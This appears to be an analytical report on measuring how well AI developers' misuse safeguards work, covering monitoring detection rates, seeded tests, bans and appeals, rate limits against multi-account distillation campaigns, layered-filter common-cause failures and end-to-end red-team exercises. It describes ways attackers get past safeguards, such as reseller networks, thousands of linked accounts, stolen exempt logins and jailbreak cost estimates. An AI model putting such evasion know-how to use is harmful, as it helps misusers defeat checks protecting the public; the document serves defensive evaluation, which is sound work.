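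In Redwood's example, specialists can read only 0.1% of queries, and the monitors catch a competent attacker's query 5% of the time. An attacker who needs 100 queries has a 99.4% chance of being caught. For simplicity, Redwood assumes that each query's chance of being caught is independent of the others. It hopes that using several monitors will prevent them from all missing the same queries, and that bans will stop attackers from practising. Bans hinder an attacker who needs trial and error, but not a user whose queries evade every monitor from the start.

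The argument also depends on how many queries an attacker needs. Redwood concedes that if one to 30 good answers were enough, this "might be a crux". At a 5% detection rate per query, an attacker who needs 10 queries has a 60% chance of finishing undetected, and one who needs 30 has a 21% chance. The objection gets stronger as models become more capable, because each answer can give an attacker more of what they need, and governments with their own experts may start to find the models worth attacking. For a narrow tool, such as one that designs proteins, a person could perhaps screen every request.

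Many attackers might try, and if 200 people each had a 0.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70%. Redwood proposes closing the service or making the monitoring much more reliable once the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the developer's models. That would work well if the 99.4% figure were right, because the developer would reach the limit after a handful of attempts. But attackers whom the monitors cannot detect would not lead to investigations, so the limit would not protect against them.

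Every developer also has a commercial reason to monitor less, because a vaccine researcher who fears a ban for ordinary work may choose a competitor with looser monitoring. Redwood acknowledges that privacy could be another obstacle, especially in cybersecurity, where the monitoring would have to cover the main service.

Redwood thinks monitoring can be less reliable for cybercrime. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model adds to the harm mainly by making their work cheaper. The damage might stay below $100 million as long as criminals get fewer than 100,000 useful answers. OpenAI now similarly says its cyber safeguards focus on making malicious use at scale harder.

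Developers have adopted much of this approach since 2024, including identity checks for their most permissive tiers. Redwood also suggested passing moderately suspicious queries to a weaker model, much as Fable 5 later did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that only trusted-user programmes can safely offer the most advanced biology capabilities, because a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical work. But developers rely more on real-time filters than Redwood did.

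Bans have not kept users out as reliably as Redwood's plan requires. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that let virologists use Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The operator returned within days and soon had subscriptions under new identities. If a banned user can return that easily, one detection does not end the campaign, and the 99.4% figure no longer applies.

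Redwood proposed testing its own plan with red teams of biologists and AI specialists, each attempting about 50 varied queries. The plan passes if the teams are very likely to be caught. A 5% chance of detecting each query would be enough to catch 92% of such teams if the queries were independent. Redwood wanted several teams, but if it caught five out of five, the true rate of catching teams could still be as low as 55%, as with the five simulated insiders.

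### Planting cases

**Seeded misuse** tests the whole monitoring chain, including logging, flags and human review, without the reviewers' knowledge. A few people at the developer know about the test. Testers set up accounts that resemble those of ordinary customers and send requests that the monitoring ought to catch, while the system withholds any dangerous answers. If live requests are too risky, testers can insert finished records into the logs, which tests the flags and the reviewers but not the logging. Similarly, airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

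The planted cases should vary in subject, language and subtlety, and results should be reported separately for each kind. Some should be harmless work that resembles misuse, such as vaccine research, so that the test also measures false flags. Planted cases must be rare, because reviewers who expect one flag in ten to be a test will read more carefully than usual. Someone who knows about the test must also stop reviewers from reporting a planted case to the police.

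If the developer catches 80 of 100 planted campaigns, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 71% to 87%. That estimate covers only the kinds of campaigns the testers thought of. Real misusers may do something else, so developers also need methods that use real traffic.

In a **blind review**, a second team judges a sample of real traffic without seeing the first team's decisions. The sample has to include requests that nobody flagged. When misuse is rare, a simple random sample can easily miss it. If the second team reads 3,000 of ten million unflagged requests and finds no misuse, there could still be up to 10,000 harmful ones (the 95% upper bound from the rule of three). It is more efficient to sample heavily just below the flagging threshold and lightly elsewhere, then weight the results to match the full traffic.

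The overlap between two teams' findings also helps to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose the teams read the same material independently. The first finds 60 cases, the second finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second team therefore found two-thirds of the first team's cases. If it also found two-thirds of all cases, its 50 cases imply a total of 75. The two lists together contain 70, so both teams missed about five. If the teams tend to miss the same kinds of cases, the true number is higher.

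**Replay** means running today's monitoring on the records of past incidents. The evaluator feeds in the requests in their original order and notes when the first flag appears, how many harmful requests came before it, and what reviewers now decide. OpenAI did something like this with its decision on the Tumbler Ridge account. O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police under its revised criteria.

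Catching one replayed incident is weak evidence that monitoring works, because a developer can always write a rule that catches a case it already knows. Replay is more convincing with incidents the developer did not use to revise the monitoring. The evaluator should also run the new rules on a month of ordinary traffic, since a threshold low enough to catch every old case might produce more flags than the reviewers can read. Replay can use only incidents that someone discovered and whose records still exist, so it probably makes monitoring look better than it is.

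### What the threat reports disclose

Developers also publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The Anthropic report covers December 2025 to August 2026, with cases ranging from espionage and romance scams to software for guided rockets. Anthropic chose notable and novel cases, so their proportions don't show which kinds of misuse are common.

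For an evaluator, the most useful detail is how each case came to light. Outside tips led Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations in its report. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner alerted it to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted it to fake grassroots posts in Kenya. OpenAI has also relied on outside leads. Its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

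When an outsider reports misuse, the developer can check whether its monitoring had already flagged the account. If outsiders reported 20 operations and the monitoring had already flagged 12, its detection rate for operations of that kind would be about 60%. Anthropic's report does not give such a figure. The figure would also reveal little about how well monitoring catches someone designing a weapon in private, because outsiders mostly notice misuse that leaves public traces. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists user reports alongside the company's own detection, but user reports are unlikely to help in such cases, since the only user involved is the one misusing the model.

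Criminals used one stolen API key for about three weeks, and a French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic doesn't say when it first flagged either of them, so we can't tell how long detection took. The durations are still worrying because attacks can move much faster. In one intrusion, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so detection the next day would have been too late for that victim.

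Anthropic also discloses some failures. In a group of Chinese surveillance cases, its safeguards "did not perform uniformly", and in one case Claude complied over many sessions without intervention. The company later searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Comparing that list with the flags raised at the time would show how much the live monitoring missed.

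Only one case of misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. It was illicit distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers without permission. Stronger safeguards may well have kept misusers away from these models, but Anthropic may also have failed to notice some misuse.

OpenAI's reports have similar gaps. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of banned accounts without saying how many accounts there were or how long they ran before OpenAI detected them. The reports also give little evidence of harm. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the main evidence of harm from one romance scam was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not verify.

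### Eleven million bans

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. The first figure in the table comes from *Platform Security* (2025), and the others come from successive editions of its replacement, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025, January 2026 and July 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned |
|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 |
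| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million |

The number rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. That could reflect more misuse, better detection, stricter rules or each misuser opening more accounts. One man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news, and the Chinese AI company Moonshot reached Claude through a network of 5,380 accounts.

A ban does not always mean that monitoring detected harmful use. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban. A researcher who was redesigning toxins lost an account under the location rules, so that ban is not evidence that the biological classifier detected a danger. The classifier had let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, not to block this kind of research.

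Even a perfect count of banned misusers would leave out everyone the monitoring missed. Ten thousand such bans could be 90% of about 11,000 misusers or 1% of a million. Appeals data can't show how many misusers were missed either, because it only provides evidence about wrongful bans among people who appealed. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals.

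An estimate of how common misuse is would be more informative. OpenAI makes a related estimate when it releases a model. Its system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* uses the mix of conversations observed with an earlier model to predict that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy. That is about one violation in every 2,100 outputs, before any other safeguards act. The system card *GPT-5.5* uses the same method.

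A developer could use a similar estimate to test its monitoring. If a random sample implied 50,000 violating answers in a month, and the monitoring had correctly flagged 20,000, it would have caught about 40%. This works for common violations such as harassment, as long as the people or software judging the sample don't miss the same violations the monitoring misses. Answers that help with weapons work may be so rare that a sample of a million contains none, so the developer has to plant examples and count how many the monitoring flags.

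## Measuring rate limits and revocation

A misuser keeps getting answers until the developer cuts them off, even after monitoring has detected the misuse. The most that one person can take is roughly

accounts × limit × exposure window,

where the limit is the number of requests that each account may send per day, and the exposure window is measured in days. With one account, a limit of 200 requests a day and a window of four days, a misuser can send 800 requests. With fifty accounts that the developer has not linked to each other, the same person can send 40,000.

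Halving the limit therefore does as much as halving the window, and a misuser who can double their accounts cheaply can cancel either improvement.

An evaluator can test the limit by sending harmless requests from an ordinary account until the service refuses one. They should repeat this on every route, because a customer may be able to combine separate allowances on the app, the API and a cloud reseller. The reset time also affects the total. If an allowance of 200 requests a day resets at midnight, a four-day window that opens at midday on Monday covers parts of five days, so the maximum is 1,000 requests, not 800. A weekly allowance is weaker still, since a misuser can use all of it on the first afternoon.

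### What linking accounts changes

A developer that recognises several accounts as one customer can apply one limit to all of them.

| Accounts linked, out of fifty | Separate allowances | Most requests in four days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40,000 |
| 40 | 11 | 8,800 |
| All | 1 | 800 |

Linking also helps when the developer discovers the link only after detecting one of the accounts. Suppose each account would go undetected for three days on average, with detection equally likely at every moment and independent between accounts. With fifty accounts, the first detection then comes after an average of 3/50 of a day, or about an hour and a half. If the developer takes another day to close all fifty, they will have sent about

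50 × 200 × (0.06 + 1) = 10,600 requests,

nearly all of them during that extra day. If closing the accounts took an hour, the total would be about 1,000. A developer that links accounts well therefore gains most from making decisions faster. The calculation fails if the monitor cannot recognise what the accounts are doing, because it will then miss all fifty together.

To measure linking, testers can create groups of accounts under common control, with the developer's permission. They show the investigators one account from each group and count how many of the others the investigators find. The result depends on how carefully the testers separated the accounts, so they should include both carelessly and carefully separated groups and report the results for each.

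### Limits against thousands of accounts

The best evidence on the use of many accounts comes from illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers without permission. Distillation requires a huge number of answers, so rate limits should work better against it than against almost any other misuse.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 670 exchanges each. Much of the access came through proxy services, which resell use of the model. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

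The campaigns that Anthropic described in September were larger. The last column of the table is a calculation from its figures.

| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Zhipu, one data pipeline | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
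| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |

These averages are rough, since some accounts were probably idle on some days. Still, a limit of 200 requests a day would hardly have affected Moonshot or Xiaomi, whose accounts averaged fewer requests than many office workers send. Alibaba would have needed about 15,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500. The extra accounts would have cost more and left more traces for investigators to link, but the network Anthropic described in February already had more than 15,000.

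In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It reports that the companies spread their requests over the developers' own APIs, cloud providers and third-party aggregators, and that their systems switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one. Teams of programmers also shared premium subscriptions. The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately and for subscriptions used far more than one person could use them. Those checks might well have flagged Alibaba's accounts, but probably not Moonshot's, which averaged six requests a day.

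The agencies also recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which seems more likely to catch low-volume accounts. Anthropic recognised DeepSeek's accounts partly by their shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which are visible only across many accounts.

Criminals buy resold access too. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre partly attributes the falling cost of attacks to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency did not say how many attackers use resellers. Some attackers can also carry on after a ban by using open models, without returning to the developer.

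### When a few answers are enough

Rate limits do little to stop a misuser who needs only a few answers. Suppose ten answers are enough to cause harm and the exposure window is four days. The developer would have to set the limit at two a day to keep the misuser from getting all ten, which would make the service useless to almost everyone else. With a limit of 200 a day, the misuser could get all ten within the first hour.

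Clymer and colleagues give an example in which experts judge that a novice would not benefit from more than three successful harmful requests a day. A limit of 200 successful answers would not hinder that novice. They also concede that their kind of safety argument is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave open the problem of harms that happen too quickly for the developer to respond.

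One of Anthropic's cases shows how quickly a user can finish a project. A reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In about an hour, one of them used Claude to draft an entire grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses. The work was dual-use research and not evidence of a weapons plan, but a harmful project of the same size would have been finished before most developers could react.

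A rate limit is more useful when a misuser needs many attempts to get one answer. Suppose a filter lets through one harmful request in 1,000, independently each time. Someone who can send 800 requests has a 55% chance of getting at least one answer, while someone who can send 40,000 is almost certain to get one and can expect about 40. An evaluator should therefore express the limit as the number of useful answers a misuser could expect, which requires knowing how often the filter fails. The limit loses this added benefit once someone finds a jailbreak that works every time.

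### Timing the exposure window

The exposure window has three parts, and a developer can be fast at one and slow at another.

| Part | Starts with | Ends with | How to time it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first harmful request | A flag, tip or complaint | Planted campaigns |
| Decision | The flag, tip or complaint | An order to close the account | Unannounced drills |
| Enforcement | The order | The last request that succeeds on any route | A program that sends a harmless request every minute |

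The time a flag waits in a queue counts as decision time. If it were left out of both detection and decision time, a developer with a long backlog would look faster than it is.

A 2025 espionage case provides rare public data on how long revocation takes. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful. The ten days cover only decision and enforcement. The full exposure window also includes the time the group was active before Anthropic detected it.

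Ten days may be reasonable for untangling a state espionage operation, but it is long compared with the speed of current attacks. In another case that Anthropic describes, a criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Faster enforcement would have made almost no difference in the April 2026 case, where Anthropic contained the contractors' misuse of an API key in only 90 minutes, but the path had already been open for several weeks.

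Investigation can delay the decision to ban an account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says that it detects misuse, investigates it, attributes it where the evidence allows, and then bans the accounts. For proxy networks, Anthropic tries to attribute the activity to an organisation before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time. That may catch accounts it would otherwise miss, but at Alibaba's peak each day of waiting would have allowed nearly 3 million more exchanges. A developer that leaves an account open to learn more should record when it made that decision, who approved it and when the permission expires.

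**Drills** measure the decision and enforcement times. A tester sends the developer a realistic report about a staged account and times the response. Clymer and colleagues recommend pre-release drills to practise fixing weaknesses in the safeguards, and the same exercise works for closing accounts. Some drills should take place at night, at weekends and on public holidays. Others should involve a large customer, because staff may hesitate to cut off a company that pays millions.

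The program that tests enforcement should keep sending requests on every route the account could use. Closing an account in the app might leave an API key working, an agent running or an approval in force on a reseller's platform. Enforcement is complete when the last of these stops, even if the account page shows "banned" much earlier.

**Test keys** let an evaluator check how a developer responds to stolen credentials. The evaluator creates an API key on an account with a tiny spending cap, reports it as leaked and times how long it continues to work. The evaluator should report it through every channel a stranger might try, such as the security address, the abuse form and customer support. The evaluator can also publish a key in code, without reporting it, to see whether the developer finds it. Criminals search constantly for exposed keys, and the British agency warned that attackers using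 AI can find a forgotten key "in minutes", according to Martin. The account behind the test key should therefore return only an error or a fixed message, and record each attempt so that the evaluator can tell whether the developer or a stranger found the key first.

An average can hide slow responses. If 19 drills take 40 minutes each and one on a Sunday takes 60 hours, the average is about 3.6 hours, although no drill took close to that time. It is better to report the median and the slowest result. With 29 independent drills, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at least 90% of similar cases would finish within the slowest time observed, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

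### Checking that a banned customer stays out

A ban has little effect if the user can soon return. In the long run, a user who keeps access for *W* days at a time and needs *R* days to regain it has access for a share *W* / (*W* + *R*) of the time. With a limit of 200 requests a day, a user who is never banned can send 6,000 requests in a 30-day month. A user who is banned after every four days of access can send about 5,900 if returning takes an hour, 4,000 if it takes two days, and 1,700 if it takes ten.

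After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba soon moved its traffic to another pool. Some accounts in that second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic had either not linked the two pools or not yet acted on the link.

In a basic check, the developer bans a volunteer customer, who then tries to sign up again openly, under the same name, on each route in the inventory, including the cloud resellers. If any route accepts the volunteer, the ban has not taken effect there. The developer should also check that a customer banned from a vetted tier has not kept the exemption through a colleague's workspace or a second approved organisation.

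Unauthorised resellers need a separate check. With legal approval and the developer's cooperation, an evaluator can buy access from one, send a harmless marked phrase from an isolated computer, and search for the phrase in the developer's logs. If it appears, the evaluator can use the log to identify the account behind the reseller and time how long that account stays active. The search is needed because a reseller may be lying about what it sells, in which case an answer from it is no evidence that a ban failed. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap Claude access but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their credentials.

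### The ban evaluation

To measure how much a ban costs a misuser, Clymer and colleagues propose two tests, because constant bans would disrupt a single one.

In the main evaluation, testers try to get harmful requests past every safeguard except the bans. When the system would have banned a tester, it leaves the account open, notifies the tester, and adds a penalty to the time counted as their effort. A separate red team determines the size of the penalty in the ban evaluation by trying to get past the identity checks and regain access. Testers in the main evaluation still have a reason to avoid triggering bans, since each penalty worsens their score.

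Suppose a tester spends 20 hours getting answers to a set of harmful requests and would have lost three accounts along the way.

| Time to regain access after a ban | Time added for three bans | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 20.5 hours |
| 6 hours | 18 hours | 38 hours |
| 40 hours | 120 hours | 140 hours |

With the same filters and tester, the total effort varies almost sevenfold, so readers of the main evaluation's result need to see the ban penalty separately. The total later becomes an input to a risk estimate.

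The weakest part of the method is that the second red team cannot lawfully use stolen identities, payment cards or API keys. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave experts to adjust the result for illegal strategies. In their safety case, the claim that the penalty is conservative rests on this judgement and on the red team's skill and motivation. But many of the accounts in Anthropic's distillation cases depended on these illegal means. If the red team needs 40 hours and the experts think a criminal would need ten minutes, the result depends almost entirely on the experts' guess. A report should give both figures and the reasons for the adjustment.

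Clymer and colleagues also suggest that a developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks, or could rely on existing studies. This was reasonable in 2025, but the trade in resold accounts can make it easier for banned users to return even when the checks stay the same, so repeating the evaluation every few months would be safer. The testers should also time several returns in a row, since the second might be quicker because they have learned the process, or slower because the developer has learned to recognise them.

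An evaluator should record both the hours a banned user spends trying to regain access and the days they go without it. If a user spends an hour on an application and waits a week for a decision, the evaluator should count the hour in the ban penalty and the week in the calculation of how long the user stays out.

### Answers already given

Revoking access stops future answers but cannot recall those the user has already read, saved or passed on. According to Anthropic, Alibaba turned Claude's answers into training data for its own models, and SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors who had obtained them through intermediaries. Banning the accounts could not remove those answers from the vendors' files or from a model already trained on them.

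For each drill, evaluators should report how long it took to end the test account's access and how many answers the account received in that time. Two drills with the same four-hour window are very different if one account received three answers and the other 3,000.

The developer can still reduce the harm by finding out what the user obtained. In the espionage case, Anthropic notified affected organisations while it was still banning accounts. A drill can ask staff to list everything a test account received and everyone they would warn. Staff may be unable to do this for routes without log retention.

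### Mistaken bans and appeals

Every method of shortening the exposure window can also remove more innocent customers. Linking accounts is especially risky because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly links one pair in a billion would produce about 500 false links. Colleagues who share an office network or a company card may look like one person with many accounts. If one of them breaks the rules, a ban on all linked accounts would punish the rest.

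Anthropic's published totals put only loose bounds on the number of wrongful bans. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts and overturned 42,000 bans on appeal, or about 0.4%. If everyone had appealed and succeeded as often as those who did, it would have overturned about 1.2 million. The number of wrongful bans is probably much closer to 42,000, because someone with thousands of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But some innocent people give up, and reviewers may wrongly reject others.

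A random sample of bans would give a better estimate. A second team reviews the sampled accounts, mixed with some unbanned ones, without knowing which accounts the first team banned. If the second team examines 300 bans and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would be 114,000 of 11.4 million bans. Vetted customers need their own sample, since a mistaken ban could cut off a hospital's security team while it is responding to an attack.

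Suspending flagged customers temporarily during review can reduce the conflict between speed and accuracy. The detector described earlier flagged about 14 malicious customers and 100 innocent ones. If review takes two days and everyone keeps access until it ends, the 14 can send 5,600 requests at 200 a day each. If the developer suspends all 114 at once, the malicious customers send nothing more, but the innocent ones lose a combined 200 days of access. Cutting the review to two hours would reduce that loss to about eight days, so faster review benefits honest customers as well as safety.

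Developers can also take smaller steps before banning a user. Clymer and colleagues describe a temporary suspension after repeated suspicious requests, then a warning and a ban if the requests continue. This is lenient toward people who trigger a filter by accident, but it gives misusers more chances, so it suits harms that require many answers. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, the company can require users to verify their identity and ban only those who fail. Honest customers may then keep their accounts after a few minutes' delay, if the verification software accepts their documents.

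Evaluators can test appeals by having the developer ban volunteers without good reason. The volunteers appeal in several languages, some with a lawyer's help, and the evaluator records how many get their accounts back and how long it takes. The test should also include testers who pose as misusers, get banned for it, and appeal with a plausible excuse. If reviewers reinstate them, appeals are another way for banned misusers to regain access, and the evaluation of bans should include how long this takes.

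## Red-teaming the regime from end to end

The tests described so far each measure one part of an access regime. A regime can do well on all of them and still fail, because a single weakness may let an attacker past several parts at once.

Suppose that vetting, a real-time filter and offline monitoring each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, the share that all three miss is

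0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of attempts share a cause that defeats all three, such as a stolen login belonging to a customer with an exemption. Reviewers have already approved the owner, the filter lets more through for that account, and the people who read the logs expect to see attack code there. The overall miss rate becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

about 5.1%, or some fifty times higher.

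Testing each layer separately cannot distinguish these two situations. Three layers that each miss 10% of attempts could together miss anywhere from none to 10% of them, depending on how much their misses overlap. Improving the individual layers would not help much. If each layer missed only 1% of the attempts without the common cause, the overall miss rate would still be 5.0%, whereas halving the share of attempts with the common cause would reduce it to 2.6%.

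### Causes that several layers share

Reliability engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single fault that disables several safeguards at once. Anthropic's contractor platforms had one, because a single setting turned off both the filter's blocking and the logging of flags for people the company had not vetted.

An exemption deliberately creates a common cause of failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on tasks asking for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is usable, the model's completion rate is 2.4% for an ordinary account and 92% for one in the Daybreak Blue tier. A thief with a Blue customer's login would presumably get close to the higher rate. OpenAI still monitors these customers and blocks the most dangerous requests, but a reviewer who sees exploit code in an approved penetration tester's account has little reason to be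 alarmed.

OpenAI's threat model includes compromised accounts of trusted users. In biology, OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers and offline safeguards to "decorrelate" them. Separate training should help if the layers would otherwise learn the same blind spot from the same data, but not if logging in to one account relaxes several of them.

Some layers depend on each other by design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a cyber filter with two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, then passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier. The classifier never examines what the probe let through. If each stage misses 10% of the harmful requests that reach it, together they miss

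0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%,

not the 1% that multiplication would give. A sensitive probe can keep this figure low, but an evaluator needs to know how the stages connect before combining their scores.

The regime as a whole can also perform better than tests of its parts suggest. Someone who needs 200 attempts to get one answer past a filter leaves 199 blocked requests in the log, and a monitor that connects them can easily detect the attack. A test that planted only the successful request would underrate that monitor.

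To measure how often the layers miss the same requests, testers can send harmless stand-in requests while every layer records its decision without acting on it. If the filter actually blocked a request, the model would never answer it, and testers wouldn't learn whether the monitor would have caught it. Suppose testers make 200 attempts and each of the three layers misses 20. If the layers were independent, all three would be expected to miss the same attempt only 0.2 times. If they do so ten times, the misses share a cause, and testers can probably find it by reading those ten transcripts.

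If the true rate of complete failure is 5.1%, sixty attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. An end-to-end exercise is therefore much better at finding a common cause than at proving that none exists. It can find a cause only if the attempts involve it, and sixty attempts through the public app would never involve a stolen exempt login.

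### Planning an exercise

In an end-to-end exercise, testers are given an attacker's goal and try to get past the application, the filters, the monitoring and any bans until they achieve the goal or run out of time. The table shows a plan for an invented exercise.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A small criminal group with one competent programmer |
| Budget and time | $30,000 and 320 hours of work over eight weeks |
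| Starting point | Team A has no account; Team B has an approved customer's login |
| Knowledge | Everything public, plus a list of the routes to the model |
| Goal | Eight stand-in tasks against machines built for the test |
| People told | An executive, a lawyer and one security engineer |
| Reasons to stop | Contact with a real target, real customer data or real dangerous material |
| Result | Hours and dollars spent by each stage |

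Team A applies for access as a fictitious firm. Team B acts as an attacker who has stolen a customer's login. Testers cannot lawfully steal one, so the developer gives them a volunteer's login. Team B's result shows what happens after a theft, and someone has to estimate separately how hard the theft would be.

The developer can give written permission only for tests of its own systems and staff. Any cloud reseller, identity-verification company, contractor's employer or customer has to agree before testers touch its systems. The agreement should name the permitted methods and a person anyone can call to confirm that the test is genuine.

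The staff who review applications and read flags should not know about the exercise. The few people who do know need the authority to stop it and a way to recognise the testers' traffic, so that a real attack during those eight weeks is not mistaken for part of the test.

**Stand-ins** for harmful requests have to trigger the same controls without producing anything dangerous. They also have to be solvable. For its cyber tests of Fable 5, Anthropic built tasks that weaker models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so if a tester failed, the likely reason was the safeguards and not the model's lack of ability.

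Biology is harder, because even the list of questions may be sensitive. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer may use safer substitute questions, but point out that testers might then find the answers online. They compare three ways of scoring:

1. Testers do not know the correct answer and lose points for each wrong submission. This is the most realistic method, since a real attacker who acts on a wrong answer loses time.
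2. Testers do not know the answer but can submit as often as once every five minutes without a penalty. Clymer and colleagues use this method in their example.
3. Testers know the answer from the start and have to get the model to produce it. This makes their task easiest, so it is the most cautious method. It also removes the problem of answers that testers have already seen, provided they may not simply give the model the answer to repeat.

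**Stopping rules** protect people outside the exercise. A person watching a run can stop it only if the plan already defines what counts as going too far. The UK's AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in its cyber evaluation acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed its test design before resuming most of the tests around the end of September.

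The plan also needs a rule for what happens when testers find a serious weakness that real attackers could use. The developer should close it at once, even though that spoils the exercise. The developer can then let the testers continue in a copy of the system where the weakness is still open.

### Recording effort instead of a pass or a fail

At the end, the testers report how much work each stage took. The figures below are invented.

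| Hours of work until | Team A, no account | Team B, exempt login |
|---|---|---|
| The team has a usable account | 12 | 0 |
| It gets its first working answer | 45 | 1 |
| A reviewer reads a flag about it | 50 | Not within 320 |
| The developer ends its access | 58 | Not within 320 |
| It completes all eight tasks | Not within 320 | 6 |

The hours are more informative than a pass-or-fail result, which would record only one success and one failure for the developer. Team A got an answer before anyone noticed the team, so the developer was lucky that one answer was not enough. With its login, Team B faced almost no difficulty and never triggered the monitoring. "Not within 320 hours" is also more useful than "secure", because a patient attacker might spend 1,000.

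The plan has to define in advance what counts as a successful jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. With no agreed definition, each side could choose one that suited it. Anthropic has since drafted a jailbreak severity scale with its Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. To judge how reassuring that is, readers need to know how "critical" is defined and how many hours testers spent searching.

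Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. They then plot the number of requests each tester has gotten the model to fulfill against the time spent evading safeguards. A later calculation can convert that curve into an estimate of risk.

Money and computing time can also measure effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak four leading models reliably. The costs varied more than a hundredfold, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' example has up to $30,000, so this result covers less than half of that attacker's budget.

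OpenAI reports that part of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra took about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the hours spent running the tested model. The automated testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which outsiders cannot, so this figure does not measure how long a criminal would need to get past the safeguards.

### Skill, pay and freedom

If the testers are less skilled than the attackers, the effort figure will be too high and the developer will overestimate its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues therefore set rules meant to make the red team at least as dangerous as the novice it represents.

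The developer would hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards and also run a public bounty programme, because a more varied group will try more methods. Contractors would get a wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, while bounty hunters would be paid only for success. The developer would drop contractors who do much worse than the others, partly to keep the contractors from getting bored. None of the testers should own shares in the developer, since a shareholder gains if the model passes and goes on sale.

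The wage matters because bounties can pay badly on average. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it calculated to be $520 an hour for someone who succeeded in 50 hours. Someone with a 1% chance of success could expect $260 for the same 50 hours, or about $5 an hour, and might reasonably give up early.

Commercial testers who want another contract may hesitate to press an unwelcome finding. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. All four have long working relationships with OpenAI, which says these relationships help the testers learn its policies and refine their methods. That familiarity probably does make them better testers. A bonus for successful attacks would reduce the concern about their incentives, as would a second team that the developer did not choose.

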